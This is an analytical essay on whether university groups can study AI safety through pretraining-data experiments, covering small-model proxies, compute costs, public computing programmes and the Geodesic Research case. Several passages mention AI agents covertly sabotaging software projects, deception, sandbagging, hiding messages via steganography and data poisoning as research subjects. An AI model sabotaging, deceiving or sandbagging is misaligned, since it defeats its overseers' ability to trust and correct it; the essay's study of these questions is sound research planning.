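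Even the direction of an effect can change with model size. In one of these earlier studies, safety training made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable, but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters more capable. An academic who had tested only small models would have concluded that safety training reduces capability, which was false for the large ones. The loss of general ability that Tice and colleagues found in their 6.9-billion-parameter models could also grow or shrink with model size.

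Even a large model can be a poor proxy for models of other sizes. Young and his co-authors' experiment with Nemotron 120B used documents that tied misbehaviour to a new token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that the method was not consistently effective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one. The researchers had tuned the documents and other settings on the 120-billion-parameter model, and they think this tuning matters more than model size. If so, a failed experiment on a small model might mean only that its settings were wrong.

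### Behaviours that small models cannot show

The most serious problem is that small models cannot do some of the things safety researchers worry about. To secretly sabotage a software project, an AI agent must understand the project, form a plan, carry it out over many steps and hide what it is doing. A 1-billion-parameter model will fail long before the end, whatever its training data. If it never completes the sabotage, researchers cannot tell whether it lacked the inclination or only the ability.

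Suppose a change in the data halves the share of cases in which a model attempts sabotage, from 20 to 10 per cent, but only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The rate of successful sabotage then falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. Researchers would need about 235,000 trials of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If the model could never succeed, counting successes would not reveal the drop in attempts, however many trials they ran.

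Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring something simpler. A model can answer two-choice questions without devising a plan, and Tice and colleagues designed theirs to show, "without requiring advanced capabilities", how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. They also gave their models a personality test covering traits such as narcissism. Even these tests required some preparation, so the team included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to familiarize the models with the format.

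Measuring probabilities could make such tests more sensitive, as it did for the programming tasks. A small model may never write a deceptive answer but still give it a higher probability after training on one dataset than after training on another. This difference is useful if the model understands why the answer is deceptive, but otherwise it may reflect only how familiar the words are.

A bigger weakness of simple tests is that a model's answers may not predict its actions. In OpenAI's experiment, documents about AI behaviour changed a model's answers but had no significant average effect on agentic tasks, and Baines and colleagues' models still endorsed a charter that they had largely stopped following. Both studies used models far larger than most academics can pretrain, so small size alone doesn't explain the gap. Researchers can't use a small model to close it, because they can observe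 only the model's answers.

Another approach is to study part of a complex behaviour in a simple setting. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends this for finding out when models learn dangerous skills from harmless data. In the invented world of drugs and side effects, for example, even a 135-million-parameter model could work out facts that the researchers had removed. Researchers could study deception in a similar way, for instance by testing whether a model gives a false answer when the prompt offers a reward for it. But a model could pass every such test and still deceive people when it has to combine several skills over a long task.

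Short interventions on full-sized models avoid the problem of predicting large models' behaviour from small ones, but they don't work for experiments that withhold data from training. Neither small models nor short interventions are adequate for studying complex behaviour that depends on what a model has never read.

### Questions that a small academic run can settle

Small experiments are well suited to disproving general claims. For example, removing harmful text made SafeLM's 1.7-billion-parameter models less safe. This shows that removing such text does not always make a model safer, even if the result does not hold in every larger model.

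Small models can also expose weaknesses that larger models are likely to share. If a small model can work out withheld facts from the remaining text, a more capable model trained on the same text probably can too. A small model's failure to do so is much less informative, because a large model might make an inference that the small one missed. Similarly, a safeguard that fails quickly in a small model is a poor candidate for a large one, unless the failure comes from badly chosen settings.

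Academics can use small runs to compare filters for training data. They can find out whether hiding individual words works better than deleting documents, how many mistakes a classifier can make before a filter becomes useless, and whether a filter damages knowledge of related subjects. A ranking of filters is most trustworthy when the differences are large and the order stays the same at several model sizes.

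An academic group could run such a study. Suppose it compares two recipes at 150 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each and 20 tokens per parameter. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, the 18 runs would take about 460 H100-hours. Trying five learning rates for each recipe at the two smaller sizes would add about 160. The whole study would then take less than a week on four H100s, though somewhat longer in practice because small models use GPUs less efficiently. By the 6*ND* formula, it would use 5 to 6 per cent of the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens.

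Using the released *DataDecide* models would take even less compute. Training them took about 820,000 H100-hours, roughly 40 times as much as one of Tice and colleagues' full runs, but anyone can download them. A group could test models trained on all 25 recipes for toxic text and check whether the recipes rank in the same order in the small models as in the 1-billion-parameter ones. This would measure how reliable small proxies are for at least one safety property without any new training.

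Better-funded teams can use small models to choose what to test at a larger size. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers added written reflections to some training documents. They trained five main versions at two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, but tested finer variations only at the smaller size. By the 6*ND* formula, each small run takes about 500 H100-hours and each large one about 4,500. A university group could do a few small runs and leave the larger ones to a partner with more hardware.

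Small runs cannot show how much an intervention would help a commercial model, how much general ability the model would lose, or how much fine-tuning the intervention would withstand. A negative result also cannot rule out an effect that appears only in larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists how model and dataset size affect data curation as an open question. Answering it will require testing the same intervention at many sizes, including some that most universities cannot afford.

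The fifth premise is therefore wrong about many basic questions, such as whether a filter leaks information and which of two clearly different filters works better, but it is right about the size of effects in large models and about behaviour small models are incapable of. With little compute, an academic can test whether a model trained without virology papers is worse at virology, but not whether a model that has never read about deceptive AI would be less likely to sabotage a month-long software project.

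## Public and charitable computing programmes

A university group doesn't have to own the hardware for a pretraining experiment. Governments in the United States and Europe lend researchers time on national supercomputers, and some charities and safety institutes offer GPUs or the money to rent them. The sixth premise is that more of this compute would change what academics study. This is true only if safety researchers can get allocations large enough for pretraining and prefer data-level work to bigger versions of what they already do.

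### The American and British programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started in 2024 as a pilot coordinated by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder. It gives researchers time on machines that government agencies, universities and companies provide. CSET estimated that the pilot's first six resources were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. The cloud company Voltage Park donated one million H100-hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. This would cover about 50 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues, at about 20,000 H100-hours each. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, so an equal split of the donation would give each project fewer than 1,250 hours.

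NSF is now turning the pilot into a long-term programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead a new operations centre with a five-year, $35 million award for organisation, services and coordination.

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* call is open to researchers at American universities, non-profits and government bodies, and to small companies with federal grants. Projects last 12 months. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* describes a three-page application and a monthly cycle in which requests submitted by the 15th get a decision by the end of the following month. New users can first ask for a start-up allocation of about three months to get their code running.

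NAIRR's machines come from many providers, so it has no standard allocation and applicants must estimate what they need. The NAIRR Pilot's (2025) slides for applicants list problems with resource estimates among common reasons for rejection. A group that has never pretrained a model is at a disadvantage because it must estimate the compute needed for a kind of run it has never done.

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects, in 2024, came close to being a call for safety projects, as it emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". The call at Argonne covers all of the pilot's focus areas, so safety projects now compete with projects from the rest of science.

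The British programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), has one very large machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 GH200 chips in it, each containing a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Running continuously, they would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. The programme's other computer was initially Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge, but the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Zenith, also at Cambridge, in its place.

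British academics have two main ways to get time on the AIRR supercomputers, both through the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a "Gateway" route for first-time users and tests, which provides up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months. The larger route, described in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, provides between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI over 6 or 12 months. According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, Gateway applications are accepted at any time and decided promptly, while the larger route has fixed deadlines. Neither route provides money. A third route, "Rapid Access", described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, provides 20,000 GPU-hours but is open only to small and medium-sized businesses.

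The large route is for work in priority areas of AI for science, including materials, nuclear fusion, medical research and "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". AI safety is not listed. A safety group could try to present a pretraining study as a scientific investigation of AI, but it would compete with projects that the call explicitly invites.

Competition for time on Britain's public AI supercomputers is growing. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports on a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which covers 414 projects run by researchers at 43 British universities on the resource's two original machines. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but demand was already starting to strain it. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, published a year after Isambard-AI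 opened, counts around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. Every call so far has attracted more applications than it could accept.

The government has promised to expand AIRR to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. But Salmon also cites a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that demand for AI compute will rise roughly thirtyfold by 2031. References to AI grew faster in the arts and humanities than in any other academic field. Safety researchers can therefore expect to share the new machines with many more disciplines than use the current ones.

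### European and Swiss supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) lets researchers and companies in participating countries use each other's supercomputers. Its *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three open routes, mostly for business. "Playground" is for small companies, start-ups and beginners, and "Fast Lane" is for small companies and start-ups that need more compute. The third, "Large Scale", is meant for industrial applications, according to *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), slides from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

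Academics have a separate route to computing time for AI projects funded by EU programmes, but how much it provides is uncertain. The slides from IT4Innovations give a range of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours, while IT4Innovations' *Get access* gives the same numbers in GPU-hours. A node is one of the many computers in a supercomputer. If each node has four GPUs, as is common, the range in the slides is four times as much computing time as the range in *Get access*.

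The Swiss AI Initiative, a programme led by the country's federal technology institutes, allocates time on a supercomputer called Alps. It planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU-hours in 2026. Small projects can request up to 32,000 GPU-hours and are reviewed monthly. A call for large projects, for requests above 500,000 GPU-hours, opens twice a year. The initiative's *4th Call for Large Projects* reports that the previous large call allocated 8.5 million GPU-hours, enough for 17 projects at 500,000 each.

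EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* requires at least one key participant from the federal institutes or, for a small grant, from any Swiss academic institution, so teams from abroad need a Swiss partner. One of its call texts includes "safe, efficient, and socially aligned AI" among the programme's aims. A safety study would therefore fit more easily here than under the British list of sciences, although there is no separate safety call.

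### Compute and money reserved for safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, runs a cluster specifically for this field. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100s that are free to use for research on machine learning safety, with a team to support users. CAIS set up the cluster because it believed the cost of compute was preventing many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work. But the application form is closed to new users, and even when it was open, the cluster was mainly for professors because capacity was limited.

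The cluster is large by academic standards but small for repeated pretraining. Based on timings by Khandelwal and colleagues, a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about two and a half times as long to train on A100s as on H100s. One 20,000-hour run would therefore take the entire CAIS cluster eight days, leaving no capacity for other users. Twelve runs, enough for four conditions with three random seeds each, would take more than three months.

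The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and could come with cloud computing credits. The fund is closed, and AISI is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

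AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and planned decisions for November, so the wait was not especially long. But most of the 800 applicants received nothing, and a professor cannot plan a two-year research programme around a fund that may not reopen.

The average grant is about £450,000. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* converts the fund's original £15 million to $20 million. At that exchange rate and $3 per GPU-hour, an average grant spent entirely on compute would buy 200,000 GPU-hours, enough for ten full training runs, though in practice salaries would take much of the money. The UK government also announced up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business. Split equally among the 60 projects, the full £5 million would buy each about 37,000 GPU-hours, which is less than two runs.

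### How many runs an allocation buys

The following table converts each programme's limits into pretraining runs of 20,000 GPU-hours. It leaves out NAIRR, which has no standard size, and the British route for businesses.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Decision | Full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Rolling | 0.5 |
| UK AI Open Access | 50,000–1,400,000 | After fixed deadlines | 2.5–70 |
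| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | 2 working days | 0.25 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 4 working days | 0.5–2.5 |
| EuroHPC for EU-funded research | 20,000–90,000 | About 1 month | 1–4.5 |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000–2,400,000 | About 2 weeks | 2.5–120 |
| Swiss small projects | Up to 32,000 | Monthly reviews | Up to 1.6 |
| Swiss large projects | More than 500,000 | Two calls a year | More than 25 |

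The last column assumes that every GPU is about as fast as an H100. On a machine with A100s, the number of runs would be about 60 per cent lower.

A study with four conditions takes 80,000 GPU-hours, or 240,000 with three random seeds per condition. None of the entry-level routes offers close to either amount. The EuroHPC route for researchers could just about cover one seed per condition. If its limits are in node-hours, it could cover all three.

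A British group could run the whole repeated study through the large AIRR route, using 240,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the maximum. Spread over six months, that means running 55 GPUs continuously. With 128 GPUs at once, the group would finish each run in under a week and all twelve in about eleven weeks.

Swiss grants leave a gap for the repeated study, which is more than seven times the size limit for a small grant but less than half the size the large call is meant for. The gap may be narrower in practice, because the Swiss AI Initiative's earlier *2nd Call for Large Grants* accepted smaller requests. If the current large call does not, a team would have to enlarge its study to qualify, for instance by adding conditions or training larger models.

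The smaller allocations cover many more runs when the experiments need less compute. A midtraining run on a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 1,420 H100-hours, so a Gateway award would cover seven, enough to compare four data mixtures once. A small Swiss grant would cover the same comparison with five seeds. Either would also cover well over 100 runs that pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. Most groups that already have four H100s could do some of this work themselves, but these programmes would also let a group with only gaming cards do it.

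Public programmes offer enough compute for a controlled pretraining study, but only through the allocations that are hardest to get. The programmes with fast decisions offer amounts suited to midtraining, small models or large fine-tuning experiments. A researcher who wants results before the next conference deadline has a reason to design a project around one of these faster programmes, even if a much larger allocation is possible in principle.

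### Geodesic Research

Geodesic Research, the British non-profit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, is the best-documented case of a safety group using public compute for pretraining. Tice and colleagues write that their "compute-intensive research was only made possible" by three supporters, including the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI. Without this support, their three new models alone would have cost more than $100,000.

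Geodesic Research's founders changed methods. According to a funding application by the group, Puria Radmard had led its earlier work on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text. Cameron Tice had been the lead author of a paper on detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Researchers usually study both subjects with existing models. The two founders then helped pretrain several models from scratch, as the sixth premise predicts.

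But the group had also gained Kyle O'Brien, who had led the earlier study of filtering biology out of pretraining data and came to Geodesic through a research fellowship. He brought experience of large training runs and, according to the application, "strong relationships with UK AISI". AISI later gave the group about $500,000 worth of H100 time for the first quarter of 2026. Expertise helped attract compute here at least as much as compute attracted people to the subject. Tice and colleagues also say that several essays on how writing about AI might shape AI systems inspired their interest and parts of the experiment. Someone with the same GPU-hours but without these colleagues and ideas might have studied something else.

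Geodesic Research still needed money for staff after getting the compute. In the same application, it asked for $450,000 for six months, with $330,000 for three researchers' salaries and $120,000 for someone to manage operations. "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck," the group wrote. Radmard wanted to pause his doctorate to work full-time, and he needed funding as well as free GPU-hours to do so.

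That sentence is good evidence that money to pay people matters, but it doesn't show that compute was never the problem. A group with half a million dollars' worth of GPU time will naturally find that something else is holding it back. Before the group had that time, its researchers couldn't repeat their experiment with different seeds because extra runs cost too much.

Geodesic's next step is harder to reconcile with the premise. At $1.75 to $3 per GPU-hour, $500,000 buys roughly 8 to 14 full runs, so the group could have afforded at least a second seed for each of its four main models, but it has moved away from full pretraining. *Announcing Geodesic Research* describes access to Isambard-AI, the partnership with AISI and a nearly final grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The group planned to use these resources to midtrain large open-weight models and then test them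 under demanding reinforcement learning. It was mostly using a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

Geodesic chose midtraining because midtraining had given it good results and because it wanted to work with more capable models than it could pretrain. Advisers at leading companies had also told the group that the companies could adopt midtraining methods more easily than methods that require a new model from scratch. This last reason has nothing to do with compute. Geodesic wants companies to use its findings, so it chose experiments similar to the changes they are willing to make.

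More compute made Geodesic's experiments larger and moved them later in training. The experiments still use far more compute than ordinary academic fine-tuning. O'Brien notes that midtraining a model of this size takes more effort and compute than lighter fine-tuning methods, and makes iteration slower.

One case is enough to show that a small organisation outside the major companies can do controlled pretraining research once it has access to a national machine, but not how often this would happen. Geodesic is also an unusual beneficiary, because it is not a university department and much of its compute came through a partnership with a government institute, which most academics don't have.

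### A team with people but no GPUs

Another proposal supports the premise more directly. *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, posted on Manifund, a website where researchers seek charitable funding, proposes applying fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning at five points during pretraining. The team would first train 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, then 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, using two random seeds for all pretraining and four for the later stages.

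The full budget is $772,950. It includes $742,500 for 247,500 hours on H200s, $23,000 for using commercial models to convert data and grade answers, and smaller amounts for storage and a conference. It includes nothing for salaries, so this team apparently already has the people it needs. Geodesic, by contrast, had GPUs and needed money to pay people.

Pretraining accounts for about 92 per cent of the planned GPU-hours, excluding the team's 15 per cent allowance for failed and trial runs. Most of this pretraining is needed because the team varies when the intervention starts. If it intervenes after 20 per cent of the tokens, it must train on the remaining 80 per cent before comparing the result with the others, and repeat this for every method and seed. In the larger experiment, two ordinary models take 20,000 GPU-hours, and completing the 32 altered versions takes another 160,000. All the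 post-training takes less than 10,000.

The team allows 10,000 H200-hours for each ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. A run as efficient as those of O'Brien and colleagues would take about 6,200 H200-hours. Planning for slower runs is sensible in a grant application, but it means an allocation may cover fewer runs than it would at ideal speeds.

Using one pretraining seed would halve the team's request to about $390,000, but the team would not learn how much results vary between pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues made the same compromise. Two members of the team are based in Britain, and both versions of the project would fit within the size limits of the large AIRR route, but it is unclear whether reviewers would regard it as AI for science.

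### Counting funded safety projects

Lists of funded projects might show whether researchers use large allocations for pretraining. The University of Bristol describes ten projects on Isambard-AI. Two are about AI security, and both trained language models from scratch to study the effects of pretraining data. One is Geodesic's study, and the other is the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

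Two out of two is striking, but a university chose the ten stories for publicity, so they are not a random sample of the roughly 1,000 projects. Pretraining also advertises a supercomputer better than a steering experiment that would have run on a desktop. Researchers with university affiliations took part, but neither study came from an ordinary university group using an open call.

The other projects show that academics in other fields do pretrain models on public compute. A team from Manchester and University College London (UCL) used 50,000 GPU-hours to pretrain and fine-tune more than 600 financial forecasting models. Another UCL group used more than half a million GPU-hours to build language models for Welsh, Irish and other languages of the British Isles. That group also studies how far models generalise from their training data rather than memorise it, work that safety researchers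 could build on.

In a similar American example, NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* credits the pilot with enabling Hubble, an open-source tool from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for studying why language models repeat passages from their training data. Preventing a model from revealing copyrighted or personal text is a safety question in a broad sense, but a count limited to alignment would probably leave out such work.

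The Alignment Project is the best list for a proper count because all 60 of its projects are about alignment. The three that AISI describes in detail are hard to classify from their summaries:

| Project | Main idea | Likely training |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Record where web text comes from and how trustworthy it is | Possibly pretraining or midtraining |
| Mechanism and information design | Apply the economics of incentives to AI systems | Probably none |
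| Precision optimisation | Use a training procedure with more predictable results | Possibly from scratch |

Scientist AI, from the non-profit LawZero, comes closest to a data-level intervention, since one aim is to keep a model from picking up undesirable behaviour from human writing. The third project, at Stanford, would test its training procedure "at meaningful scale", which may well involve pretraining but would not necessarily change the data.

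Between two and four of the five projects (the two safety projects from Bristol and these three) train a model from scratch. This sample is too small and too favourably selected to support conclusions about the whole field. But AISI has published the full list of its grants, so reviewers could ask each team which model it starts from and how many GPU-hours it expects to use. Many teams would probably need very few GPU-hours, because the 60 projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

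### Small shares, missing engineers and the wording of calls

One objection to public computing programmes is that they divide their machines too finely for pretraining. This was true of Isambard-AI at first, when only the first, much smaller phase of the machine was running. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes almost 60 projects that together used around 100,000 GPU-hours in the early months of 2025. That is an average of about 1,700 each, enough for one midtraining run but less than a tenth of what a full pretraining run needs.

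At full size, Isambard-AI could give 1,000 projects an average of at most 48,000 GPU-hours a year, or a little over two runs each. Actual allocations vary widely. One air pollution project needed only 384 GPU-hours (two days on eight GPUs), while the University of Bristol also describes a company that received a million GPU-hours to train a model for diagnosing dementia. Ten repeated pretraining studies of 240,000 GPU-hours each would use only 5 per cent of the machine's yearly capacity, so they are technically feasible, and whether to give safety research that share is a political choice.

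The shortage of engineers is a stronger objection, consistent with both Geodesic's experience and the CSET survey, in which researchers more often lacked people and data than compute. AIRR awards come without money, so a group that wins a million GPU-hours still has to pay someone to use them. An earlier "Innovator" route offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, according to Startup Networks' *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. UKRI expected applicants to have already used a smaller award, and otherwise treated the first month as a trial. It released the full allocation only after a team had shown that its work was feasible on the machine. This helps prevent wasted runs on an expensive computer, but it favours groups that already have the skills.

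Switzerland has tried to provide both compute and engineering support. The Swiss AI Initiative's *2nd Call for Large Grants* offered up to 1 million Swiss francs per project for staff and research expenses, from a total of 2 million. It also offered 48 person-months of engineering time, shared by all the funded projects. This is probably a better model for data-level safety research than offering only GPU-hours, because a team with one good engineer and enough compute could do work that neither would make possible alone.

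Data are less of an obstacle because academics can use open collections, though public compute doesn't give them access to companies' private training data.

Calls for proposals could also steer researchers toward post-training, whatever hardware the programmes offer. One of the Alignment Project's priority areas is AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, which covers subjects such as reward models, monitoring and unlearning. Only one of its many suggestions explicitly concerns unusual pretraining data. It proposes studying what large models can do when pretrained only on text written before language models existed.

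But this was one area among several, and the fund's broad goals would also allow data-level work. AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes the question of how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions in the first place, which is what Geodesic's added documents were meant to achieve. The general computing programmes don't favour post-training over pretraining, but most no longer single out safety. A researcher can get money for alignment from one funder and a large amount of compute from another, but must satisfy two sets of reviewers with different priorities.

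### How to test whether compute changes the method

Because more researchers apply than these programmes can support, funders could test the sixth premise without spending more on compute, by comparing groups that narrowly won an allocation with groups that narrowly missed one. The two should be similar in ability and interests, so any later difference in how many pretrain models would probably be due to the award.

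The Alignment Project allows a rough version of this comparison, between 60 funded projects and 41 shortlisted projects that did not get a grant. Its grants combine money, compute and expert advice, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of compute. An AIRR call that awards only GPU-hours would be better, provided enough safety groups applied. Researchers should also look at what each group does after the award ends. The proposal fixes the funded project's method, so any change in the group's interests is more likely to show in its next project.

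A funder could go further and offer successful safety groups a choice between 240,000 GPU-hours and the same value in salaries. If a lack of compute keeps them from pretraining research, most should take the GPU-hours and use them for data-level work. Geodesic asked for salaries once it had the compute, while the team on Manifund asked almost entirely for GPU-hours. But both already wanted to do pretraining research, so the sixth premise is well supported for groups like these and largely untested for the many academics who have never shown an interest in such research.
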